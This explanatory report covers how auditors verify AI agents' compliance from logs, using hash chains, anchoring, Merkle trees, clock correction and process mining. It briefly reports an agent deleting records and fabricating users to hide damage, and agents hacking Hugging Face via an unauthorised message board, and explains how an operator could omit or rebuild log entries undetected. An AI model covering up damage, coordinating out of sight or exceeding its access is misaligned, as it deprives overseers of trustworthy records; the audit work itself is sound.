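Even a proper grant does not show what the person understood. Asking for approval of every action may make this worse because people start to approve by habit, so Zhao defends batch approvals with a clear scope. Huang (2026) raises a different problem in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. A record might contain 47 approvals of individual steps but no sign that anyone had considered what the steps would add up to. An auditor could then support the claim that a person approved each action, although nobody had approved the outcome.

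### The proofs

Zhao proves the general results under the following assumptions. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

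A "history" here means everything that happened in the period, plus the records of it. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose that in one history the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is identical in the two histories, so a rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

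The gateway's log separates the two histories because it contains *c*. With a complete grant log, the auditor can then contradict the claim in three steps:

1. The records show that the agent sent *c*. Independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, so the agent sent *c* in every history that fits these records.
2. The grant log is complete for the relevant period, so it would contain any grant that covers *c*.
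3. It contains no such grant, so the claim is false in every one of those histories.

Supporting a claim is much harder. Suppose the auditor has only the audited party's records, which look perfect, and the claim is true. If one email had also been sent without a grant and the audited party had omitted it, the records would be the same but the claim would be false, so no sound rule can return "supported". The same argument applies when independent records exist but a forbidden action could bypass them. For example, the processor's list covers card refunds, but an agent that could also issue store credit might return 500 euros without any payment reaching the processor. The refund claim in the table therefore covers only payments through the processor.

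Likewise, if only the audited party records approvals, the records could look the same even if nobody approved anything. An independent approval log does not help if it omits a value that the policy requires. For example, if the entry for ap-519 gave an order number but no amount, the employee might have approved 34 euros before the agent paid 340.

Signatures and hash chains do not reveal whether an entry was left out of the log, even if an outside party holds the log's latest fingerprint, because the remaining entries still pass every check.

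It is easier to contradict a claim than to support it, because one bad action is enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires records that would have revealed any bad action. Contradicting a claim can still take work. P-7 allows a person to approve a batch in advance, so a grant from February might cover an email sent in March, and the auditor needs a grant log that goes back far enough to rule that out. A flat ban is simpler to check. If the retailer forbade its agent to pay any refund above 5,000 euros, a single such payment by the agent in the processor's list would show that it broke the rule.

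The asymmetry is older than AI agents. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) covers rules that let staff use data only for a particular purpose. In its method, the auditor considers all the behaviours that could have produced the log. If the rule permits none of them, the staff broke the rule. If it permits at least one, they may have complied.

These results establish only necessary conditions for supporting a claim. In practice, the auditor also needs reason to believe that no action can bypass the independent record, and that belief depends on how the system was built.

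### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if it contains every relevant event. State E shows why integrity alone isn't enough, though vendors often offer signed logs as if it were. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

Accountants have long tested for missing records separately from false ones. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions happened, from completeness, meaning that none is missing. ACCA, an accountancy body, teaches its students that the two tests run in opposite directions. Auditors test occurrence by starting with a ledger entry and looking for the order and delivery note behind it, and completeness by starting with the orders and looking for each one in the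 ledger.

In the refund audit, a log entry for a refund that the processor never paid fails the occurrence test, even if the entry's signature is valid. A payment with no entry in the agent's log fails the completeness test.

The common claim "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" needs two checks. To detect tampering, the auditor verifies the signatures and chain against keys and a fingerprint that another party holds. To test completeness, the auditor compares the log with a record that the agent does not write. Neither check can show that tampering is impossible, or that the log is complete for events that no second record covers.

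### Where the assumptions may fail

All three records in the email case come from inside the firm. Zhao treats the authorisation server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them, which is reasonable in an audit of the agent's team. In an audit of the whole firm, the audited party controls all three records, so by Zhao's proof the auditor could never support the claim. The refund audit has half of this problem. The retailer could add approvals to its own server later, but an approval missing from its log is strong evidence of a breach, because the retailer had every reason to keep the entry. To support R-4, the auditor would need approvals that the retailer cannot write or backdate.

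A company can forge a document in an outsider's name. Ernst & Young audited Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reports that the auditors relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee between 2016 and 2018 to verify money at a Singapore bank. The bank later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held an escrow account there. Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told judges in Munich that he had created fake bank statements and balance confirmations in a trustee's name, according to The Irish Times (2023). IAASB's standard lets practitioners accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. An auditor who wants to rely on Zhao's proofs has to be stricter and get each independent record directly from its writer.

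The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is also doubtful. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who falsified records. Agents can invent data too. Huang recounts how a Replit programming agent deleted 1,206 executives' records and fabricated about 4,000 users to cover up the damage. The false entries were in a customer database, so the case does not show that an agent would forge its own log, but it makes the assumption harder to accept.

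The proofs about support still hold without the assumption, because dropping it only adds histories that could have produced the same records. The proof about contradiction becomes weaker. In State C, the agent's own entry shows that the agent, and not a person using its account, sent tx-23. If that entry could be false, the breach is no longer certain. But few companies would invent evidence against themselves, so most auditors would probably still report it.

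Zhao's verdicts also leave out materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter. Twelve unapproved refunds out of 1,000 get the same verdict as 900, because both contradict the R-4 claim, but a professional auditor would distinguish the two cases. Under the IAASB's standard, the auditor can approve a statement "except for" a limited problem, reject it if the errors are material and pervasive, or decline to conclude if too much evidence is missing. An audit of an agent should at least report the number and value of the breaches along with the verdict.

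Auditors also omit records by routinely checking only a sample of transactions. A sample can disprove a claim about "every" refund but cannot confirm it. If 12 of 1,000 refunds lack approval, a random sample of 60 will miss all 12 about 47% of the time. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no breach can still say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all refunds broke the rule. Even that requires a complete list of refunds to sample from.

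Zhao has not tested this method, so how well auditors would do with it is unknown. The proposed test is to plant known breaches in a complete set of records, delete fields, entries or a whole independent record, sign the shortened log again, and count the wrong verdicts.

The method does not cover rules that need interpretation. Nian and colleagues consider only rules that a machine can check, and Zhao excludes rules such as "discloses no identifying information". Many real rules need interpretation. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) examined 84 clauses in the US health privacy rule, HIPAA, on sending patients' information. They estimated that a program could settle every condition in only 17 clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. One clause allows a hospital to send information to the police if it believes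 that a death was suspicious, and a program cannot determine from a log what the hospital believed.

Their algorithm marks each condition as true, false or unknown and returns a shorter policy that contains only the unknown ones. An auditor could do the same with a refund policy that waived approval "in cases of hardship". A script would check the amounts and times, a person would read the customers' messages and judge the hardship, and the auditor would mark which findings depended on that judgement.

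## How does an auditor obtain a log and show that it was not altered?

An auditor can protect a log from changes only after copying it. Before then, the auditor depends on protections that the operator built into the log while the system was running. Copying the log mostly requires careful handling, and computer crime investigators established the routine long before AI agents existed. Showing that nobody altered the log before it was copied requires some mathematics and usually an outside party.

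### Copying the log

For the refund agent's log, an auditor would do the following:

1. Find the file or database to which the harness writes its entries, and ask for that, with every field and every retry.
2. Copy it through an account that can read but not write. A running agent keeps adding entries, so note the exact point at which the copy stops.
3. Compute a fingerprint of the copy before opening it, give the fingerprint to the retailer, and do all further work on a second copy.
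4. Write down who made the copy, when and from which machine, and then everyone who holds it afterwards.
5. Save the software versions in force and a description of the format alongside it.

The second step matters because ordinary use can change the source, as the hacker in the Tesla case feared. When a cloud provider stores the log, the auditor usually cannot copy a physical disk. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Acquisition, Preservation, and Analysis* (2025) covers that situation separately.

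The third and fourth steps protect the auditor as much as the retailer. If the retailer later claims that the auditor changed an amount, either side can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the original. Courts rely on the same check. According to the textbook *Practical Aspects of Computer-Related Crime and Digital Forensics*, it lets investigators verify that evidence has not changed between collection and presentation in court. The handling record is called the chain of custody, and NIST, the US standards agency, publishes an example form for it.

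The software versions are easy to forget and hard to recover. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate months later, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. The auditor needs the format description to answer simpler questions, such as whether "34000" means euros or cents, and whether an empty approval field means that nobody approved or that the software did not check for an approval.

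### Why a spreadsheet or a dashboard is weaker

An exported spreadsheet has already passed through a program that chose the fields and rows, as the Horizon extracts had. The conversion can also corrupt or drop data. Excel, for instance, stores only 15 significant digits of a number, so it can change a long order number, and each sheet holds only about a million rows. The auditor can't use the protections described below to check even an accurate export, because they apply to the exact bytes of the original entries, and exporting rearranges those bytes into columns.

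A dashboard is even weaker evidence because it shows the answer to a query at only one moment. The same query may return a different answer tomorrow, so a screenshot is often all the auditor can keep. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the common dashboards for AI agents are meant to help a cooperative operator find bugs. They are designed for settings where the operator can change the underlying log and the same party writes and reads it.

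Sometimes an auditor can get only an extract of a log. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face while coordinating on an unauthorised message board. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query its infrastructure directly and had to ask for datasets. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a selection tends to leave out agents that used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board at all, and the researchers substantially revised their report.

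A selection rule that an outsider can state in one sentence is much easier to defend than a judgement about relevance. OpenAI had copied the board's messages on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages before then, though they could not rule it out. It would have been easier to check for alterations if the system had taken fingerprints of the messages while the agents were running.

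### What a hash is

The technical name for a fingerprint is a hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a hash function as one that turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. The function is easy to compute, but finding two different inputs with the same code is infeasible. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code, which begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello".

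Changing a single character in an entry produces an unrelated hash, so the auditor has to know exactly what the software hashed. An entry with the amount 340.00 and the same entry with 340.0 have different hashes, though they describe the same refund. An unaltered log can therefore fail the check if its entries are formatted differently when the auditor hashes them. To prevent this, Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, calls for putting entries in a fixed format before hashing, with rules for field order, character encoding, times and attachments.

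### A chain of three refunds

A single hash of the whole log would have to change with every new entry. A hash chain instead gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1))

Here r_i is entry number i, h_(i−1) is the previous entry's fingerprint, and H is the hash function. A toy version of H multiplies the refund by 7, adds 3 times the previous fingerprint, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is set to 0.

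| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 euros | 7 × 85 + 3 × 0 = 595 | 595 |
| 2 | 340 euros | 7 × 340 + 3 × 595 = 4,165 | 165 |
| 3 | 120 euros | 7 × 120 + 3 × 165 = 1,335 | 335 |

Suppose nobody approved the 340-euro refund, and someone at the retailer changes the amount to 190 euros so that R-4 no longer applies. An auditor who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 115, but the log contains 165. If the forger replaces 165 with 115, entry 3 no longer matches, because its fingerprint should now be 185 but the log still contains 335.

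The toy function would be useless in practice because refunds of 340 and 1,340 euros have the same fingerprint. A real hash function covers the whole entry, not just the amount, and makes it infeasible to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

Two weaknesses remain even with a real hash function. If the retailer deletes entry 3, the first two entries still match their fingerprints, and the auditor sees a valid log of two refunds. Any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the auditor can't tell from the log alone that later entries were removed. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) report this weakness in the log of their own program, which screens AI-written plans for editing genomes.

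The other weakness is that someone who changes an entry can also recalculate the fingerprints that follow it. If the retailer changes 340 to 190 and replaces the two later fingerprints with 115 and 185, every link matches. The calculation requires no secret, and a computer can do it for a million entries in seconds. The chain therefore detects accidental changes and edits by people who can't change the rest of the log, but not changes by the audited retailer, which controls the whole log.

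### Anchoring

Haber and Stornetta proposed linking so that inventors could prove the date of an idea, as a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages does on paper. In their scheme, a time-stamping service puts information from the previous customer's certificate into each new one. The service cannot later insert a back-dated document, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have to refer to it. They acknowledged one remaining trick, preparing an entire false chain long enough to exhaust whoever checks it. A retailer that keeps its log to itself can do this easily, since no customer holds any part of the chain.

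*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs against intruders. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* sets out the design in more detail. The logging machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine in June finds the June key but cannot use it to compute the May keys. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, so it can recompute all the others and check the log. The design cannot protect entries written after the takeover, and it can reveal deletions but not prevent them. It also helps less against the retailer, which ran the machine from the beginning and could have kept a copy of every key.

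*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) is a more suitable starting point for an audit, because its method does not depend on trusting the log's keeper at any time. The keeper must regularly hand over a signed fingerprint of the whole log so far, and auditors later demand proof that the log still agrees with it. Crosby and Wallach stress that someone has to do this checking, because a keeper who knows that nobody will ever examine a particular fingerprint can change whatever it was supposed to protect.

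Anchoring means depositing the latest fingerprint with an outside party. If the retailer had deposited "three entries, 335" on the evening of the refunds, an auditor could detect the rebuilt chain because it ends in 185, and the shortened chain because it has only two entries. The auditor should get the anchored values directly from the outside party, recompute the chain from the raw copy, and compare the two at every anchor.

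The outside party could be the auditor, a commercial time-stamping service, a public log that several organisations watch, or a blockchain. In the refund case, it could also be the payment processor, if each payment instruction included the agent's latest fingerprint in a reference field. A second server at the retailer would not be enough. Brömme notes that an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering but still leaves everyone relying on the operator.

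Vendors often suggest a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their recorder around one but concede that many audits do not need it. Write-once storage suffices for internal audits, and a time-stamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed on one beforehand. A blockchain is worth having when two organisations are in a dispute and had not agreed on whom to trust. The cost depends on the network. From measurements on a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum but only $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it.

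Until an operator anchors its log by lodging a fingerprint of it, the operator can rewrite any entry made since the last anchor. At one event per second, anchoring in batches of 100 leaves 100 seconds for changes, and batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes. An operator could also postpone anchoring when something has gone wrong, so someone has to check that anchors arrive when expected. If a retailer first anchors its log in June, after hearing about the audit, the anchor doesn't show whether the retailer edited the May entries before then.

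An anchor shows that an entry existed in its present form by a certain time. A false entry will still pass every check if the retailer anchored it promptly. A log will also pass if the harness failed to record a refund, as Zhao's proof about integrity and completeness implies.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain against a later anchor, an auditor needs every entry between the two. A Merkle tree removes this requirement by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four refunds, A, B, C and D, the software first hashes each refund to get its fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, and those of C and D together. Finally, it hashes the two results into a single fingerprint, the root, which is the only one that needs to be anchored.

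To prove that C is in the log, the retailer supplies C, the fingerprint of D, and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's fingerprint, combines that with the fingerprint for A and B, and checks whether the outcome matches the anchored root. A log of four entries requires two supplied fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Because 2^20 is 1,048,576, the proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 fingerprints. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so 20 of them take up 640 bytes.

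Crosby and Wallach tested their version, the history tree, on a log of 80 million events. A proof that one event was present took 3 kilobytes, while they estimate that a plain chain might need 800 megabytes. Their tree also gives short proofs that a later log contains everything in an earlier one. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) calls these consistency proofs, and calls proofs for single entries inclusion proofs. An auditor who keeps only May's root could use a consistency proof in December to confirm that the retailer had added entries but had not changed or removed any. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, the public system for auditing the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees across the whole internet.

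An auditor who has the full raw log can recompute everything quickly and does not need inclusion proofs. These proofs help when the retailer may disclose only a few entries, for instance in a dispute with one customer.

### The Agent Flight Recorder tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each of these layers adds. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 agent events and tampered with it at ten positions, the last two entries and eight others spread through the log. At each position they tried editing the entry, deleting it and swapping it with a neighbour. They also tried a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log that share a beginning and then diverge, in order to show different histories to different people. The table gives the number of positions, out of ten, at which their verification program detected the tampering.

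| Tampering | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deletion | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The program raised no false alarms, and the plain chain detected changes to every entry except the last. A chain reveals a change because the next entry contains a fingerprint that no longer matches, and the last entry has no next entry. In a live system, the newest entry is therefore always exposed.

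The Merkle tree detected the altered last entry because the software had saved the fingerprints of all 100 entries when it sealed the batch, and the altered entry no longer matched its fingerprint. Only anchoring detected forks. Each version of a forked log is a valid chain with a valid tree, so an auditor can tell which version came first only from a root stored externally.

A plain chain caught nine edits out of ten, so the simulated forger must have changed an entry without recalculating the later fingerprints. An operator with control of the log would recalculate them and replace the saved batch fingerprints too, so the third column probably overstates how well the tree detects tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that if someone has taken over the machine, detecting that the end of the log was removed requires a copy held elsewhere. They ran the tampering tests only once, on invented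 events. Most of the outcomes follow from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the program implements it correctly. The protection used little time and storage, at about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log.

### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

Making every alteration to a log detectable causes a problem when the law requires an alteration. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their personal data. A refund log contains names, addresses and perhaps a customer's message saying that she returned a product for medical reasons. If the chain covers the text of that message, erasing it breaks the chain at that entry, and an auditor cannot distinguish the lawful erasure from a cover-up.

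The usual remedy is to store the message in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the log. When the customer asks for erasure, the retailer deletes the message, and the chain remains valid because the hash is still there. Brömme recommends the same separation for anything stored outside the company, so that prompts, personal data and transcripts stay in the company's own storage and only hashes leave it.

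A hash can reveal short or predictable content even after the content is deleted. Anyone who suspects that a hash stands for a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this. But an order number or a time left in the log may still identify the customer.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events from a batch of 100 without revealing the other 97. Destroying an event's key does not erase the event, because the software can derive the key again from the key for the whole batch. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, after making separate arrangements for any events in the batch that it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this is legally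 sufficient. They say that whether it counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining data reveal and the retention policy.

Erasing an entry's content also leaves the auditor unable to retest the decision, because the remaining fingerprint shows only that the entry existed. For R-4, the retailer could preserve some evidence by storing the amount, payment time and approval reference apart from the customer's message and, where the law allows, erasing only the message.

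A dishonest retailer could also use erasure as a pretext for removing the content of refunds that lacked approval. For routine deletions, Crosby and Wallach's tree can carry labels such as dates, so a log's keeper can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This method suits rules based on age, but for erasures at a customer's request, the auditor would have to see the requests and match them to the missing messages.

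## How is the sequence of events rebuilt from several logs?

R-4 requires approval before payment, so the auditor has to establish which came first. Intact copies of the logs don't settle this, because the approval is in one log and the payment request in another, and each machine dated its entries by its own clock. To put both on one timeline, the auditor:

1. parses each log into a common table, with one row per event
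2. converts every time to one time zone
3. estimates the error of each clock
4. joins the entries about each refund by their correlation identifier
5. marks the gaps
6. keeps every order of events that the evidence allows.

### One table from three logs

Parsing means splitting each entry into named columns, such as time, actor, action, order number and amount. The auditor keeps each entry's original text and position so the retailer can check any row against its source. If the script can't parse a line, it should add it to a list of rejects. In a log with one entry per line, the number of rows plus the number of rejects should equal the number of lines in the file.

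Time zones cause errors of whole hours, for example if the approval server uses Berlin time and the processor uses UTC, the international reference time. When Berlin's clocks go back in October, the hour from two to three in the morning happens twice, so an entry dated 02:30 without a time zone could refer to either hour. An entry can also contain several times, as the harness may record when it sent a request, when the answer arrived and when it wrote the entry. For R-4, the auditor needs the time the harness sent the request.

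A shared identifier such as RF-7316 makes the logs easy to join. One refund can have several payment attempts, however, so the auditor should keep a row for each attempt. If an entry has no identifier, the auditor can try to match it by order number, amount and approximate time. The table should label any such match as an inference.

### A clock 90 seconds slow

The agent's log records a payment request for 240 euros at 10:00:06, and the approval server records the approval at 10:01:10. By these times, the approval came 64 seconds after the request, so the refund broke R-4.

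Before reporting a breach, the auditor checks the clocks. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so the times logged for messages between machines give evidence of the difference between their clocks. The table lists four invented messages from the same morning.

| Message | Time on the agent's clock | Time on the other clock | Difference | Agent's clock is slow by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks the server for an approval | 09:41:10.0 | 09:42:40.2 | 90.2 s | at most 90.2 s |
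| Server replies | 09:41:10.4 | 09:42:40.3 | 89.9 s | at least 89.9 s |
| Agent asks the processor for a payment | 09:50:20.0 | 09:51:50.3 | 90.3 s | at most 90.3 s |
| Processor confirms | 09:50:20.6 | 09:51:50.4 | 89.8 s | at least 89.8 s |

When the agent sends a message, the difference between the message's timestamps in the two logs equals the clock error plus the travel time, so the error can't be larger than the difference. When the agent receives a message, the difference equals the error minus the travel time, so the error can't be smaller than the difference. One sent and one received message together confine the error to a narrow range, and more pairs usually narrow it further.

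The agent's clock is about 90 seconds behind the other two, which agree to within 0.4 seconds, so the agent's clock is probably the wrong one. The payment request really left at about 10:01:36, which is 26 seconds after the approval, and the refund complied with R-4. The approval would have been late only if the agent's clock had been less than 64 seconds slow, so an error of a fraction of a second doesn't change the conclusion.

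The retailer could also use a slow clock as an excuse, editing its own two logs to create a 90-second difference. It couldn't edit the processor's receipts, so the auditor should include those in the estimate. The message pairs should come from around the time of the disputed refund, because clocks drift and get reset. If someone corrected the agent's clock at noon, the log would appear to have a 90-second gap, and adding 90 seconds to the afternoon's entries could make a late approval look on time or an on-time approval look late.

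### Order without clocks

Clock estimates stop helping when two events are closer together than the remaining error. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how much of an order can be established without comparing clocks at all. Lamport defined a relation, "happened before", with three rules:

- If *a* and *b* occur in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* happened before *b*.
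- If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* happened before *b*.
- If *a* happened before *b* and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if the rules put neither before the other. Concurrent events may have occurred an hour apart, but no chain of messages connects them. If the rules put *a* before *b*, *a* could have influenced *b* but did not necessarily cause it.

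Suppose the approval server creates a random reference, ap-532, at the moment an employee approves the refund, and sends it to the agent. The agent includes ap-532 in its payment request, and the processor logs the request on arrival. The approval must have happened before the request, even if the timestamps are in the opposite order, because the agent could not have known the reference earlier. The processor's copy is important because someone could add the reference to the agent's own entry later. The argument fails if the server issues references when someone asks for approval, before anyone has agreed to the refund.

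Sequence numbers support the first rule. If the harness numbers its entries, entry 41 comes before entry 42 even if their times are identical. But the numbers show the order in which the harness wrote the entries, which may differ from the order of events. When an agent calls two tools at once, for example, the harness may write the entries in the order the answers came back. A hash chain has the same limitation.

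Lamport also described a counter that preserves this order across machines. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its counter past the attached value. If the agent sends a request at 7 and the server's counter is at 3, the server numbers the receipt 8. An event that happened before another always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before another, because a machine that rarely exchanges messages can still have a low number late in the day.

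Parent-child links also help order events. A log entry may name the event that triggered it, called its parent. If that link is correct, the entry must come after its parent. For example, when a customer's message triggers a refund, the links place every step of the refund after the message, but they don't show which of two steps with the same parent came first.

### Gaps and rival orders

A gap needs its own row in the table, such as "approval log missing, 14:00 to 15:00". Otherwise a reader may think an approval was never given when only its record was lost. Missing sequence numbers and requests without replies reveal some gaps. Nian and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* that measuring how much of a run a log covers may not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the software failed to record. They suggest logging the start and end of each phase explicitly. They also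 measure the size of the gaps, since a log that covers 90% of the phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

Sometimes two orders of events remain possible. If the corrected times put an approval 0.1 seconds before a payment request, and the clock estimate could be wrong by 0.3 seconds, the auditor should apply R-4 to both orders. If the verdicts differ and no message or reference connects the events, the order is undecidable. Sorting the table by time would hide this because it always places one event before the other.

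Listing every possible sequence soon becomes impractical, since ten concurrent events can occur in 3,628,800 different sequences. Auditors can more easily record what the evidence establishes, such as "the approval preceded the request", and examine only the pairs of events that matter to the policy. For example, R-4 doesn't depend on whether the agent looked up the order before or after checking the customer's address.

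### Sorting the same entries four ways

Auditors can combine the logs into a single list of events in time order. Some breaches are very hard to see in that order, so auditors also rearrange the same rows to look for different problems.

| Sorted by | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|
| Time | Most unapproved refunds fall within 15 minutes, during a failure of the approval server |
| Case (one refund) | The agent paid after a retry and skipped the approval step |
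| Actor | One employee approved 40 refunds in two minutes, too fast to have read them |
| Affected object (order, card or account) | Two refunds of 170 euros on one order, or refunds for ten customers sent to the same card |

The two refunds of 170 euros look correct under the first three arrangements if each has its own correlation identifier. Grouping by actor requires consistent names. An employee who appears as "m.keller" in one log and as user 2207 in another will look like two people, and several agents that share an account will look like a single agent.

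### Process mining

Process mining automates the view by case. The software needs at least three columns: a case, an activity and a time. It collects the events of each case, puts them in order, and draws a map of the paths that the cases took, with the number that took each. For the 1,000 large refunds in May, the map would have three main paths:

- 960 refunds: request, approval, payment
- 28 refunds: request, failed attempt, retry, approval, payment
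- 12 refunds: request, failed attempt, retry, payment.

The auditor didn't have to suspect retries beforehand. The third path stands out because it has no approval.

In conformance checking, the auditor first writes down the permitted sequence of steps. Software then compares each refund with that sequence and reports any required step that is missing and any step that occurs where the rule doesn't allow it. If a refund was requested, paid and then approved, the software would report that the approval was in the wrong place. A single count of deviations isn't very informative, because a harmless extra lookup and a missing approval each add one.

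Both techniques inherit any errors in the table. If the agent's clock were not corrected, every refund the agent paid within 90 seconds of approval would appear to break R-4. The choice of case also matters, because the two refunds of 170 euros would appear together only in a map with one case per order.

In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs as an Analytical Procedure in Auditing* (2014), Mieke Jans, Michael Alles and Miklos Vasarhelyi turned a global bank's purchasing records into an event log and used process mining to analyse the paths that purchases had taken. They found payments without approval, breaches of the bank's own procedures, and cases in which one person had carried out steps that the rules divide between two people. The bank's internal auditors had missed these problems when they examined the same data by conventional methods.

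The comparison is good because both groups had the same data, but it comes from a single bank, and the researchers themselves judged which anomalies were relevant to an audit. An anomaly in a purchasing log may have an innocent explanation in a paper file or an email. The study supports adding process mining to ordinary audit work. A purchasing process with fixed steps is probably easier to analyze than an agent that chooses its own steps.

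### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some securities traded at one cent. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had to rebuild the sequence of events from the records of many exchanges and brokers. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) called reconstructing even a few hours "an enormous undertaking". Trading took place in microseconds, but data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated. According to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010), the data covered more than 19 billion shares and included each exchange's best quotes for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day.

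The resulting timeline for the futures market, in New York time, was roughly this:

- **About 2:32 p.m.** A large trader began selling E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.
- **About 2:45 p.m.** The gap between buying and selling prices widened significantly, and some active traders partly withdrew.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** The futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then rebounded.
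- **About 2:51 p.m.** The large trader finished, having continued to sell during the recovery.

The final report, CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, emphasized the large trader's role. In a passage that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, it describes a program set to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program sells faster when everyone else trades more. The selling began 13 minutes before the pause, which makes it a plausible cause, but the order of events alone can't prove that. The preliminary report noted that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. It treated the idea that one market had led the others down as a hypothesis for further work.

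Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* describes how dozens of regulators spent four months working with records that did not match and were sometimes inaccurate. Even then, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the agency's staff could not use the existing audit trails to rebuild the order books (the lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell) accurately or completely.

The defects resemble those in the refund logs. One source contained completed trades but no orders, and gave the date of each trade without the time. Brokers used different names for the same customer. The combined trades of a broker's customers could look like manipulation when no single customer had done anything wrong, or could hide a customer who had. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, ran more than 150 checks on each order event and rejected almost 425,000 reports a day for correction.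 But when one firm reported sending an order that another had no record of receiving, neither corrected its report, so a small number of events never matched.

The SEC responded with Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to plan a single audit trail that would follow each order from its origin to its execution or cancellation. The SEC first proposed giving each order one identifier for its whole life. After objections, it instead required the central database to be able to link all of an order's events accurately. An operator of several agent systems could do the same. A single identifier makes the logs easier to join, but a chain of links between neighbouring events also works if no link is missing.

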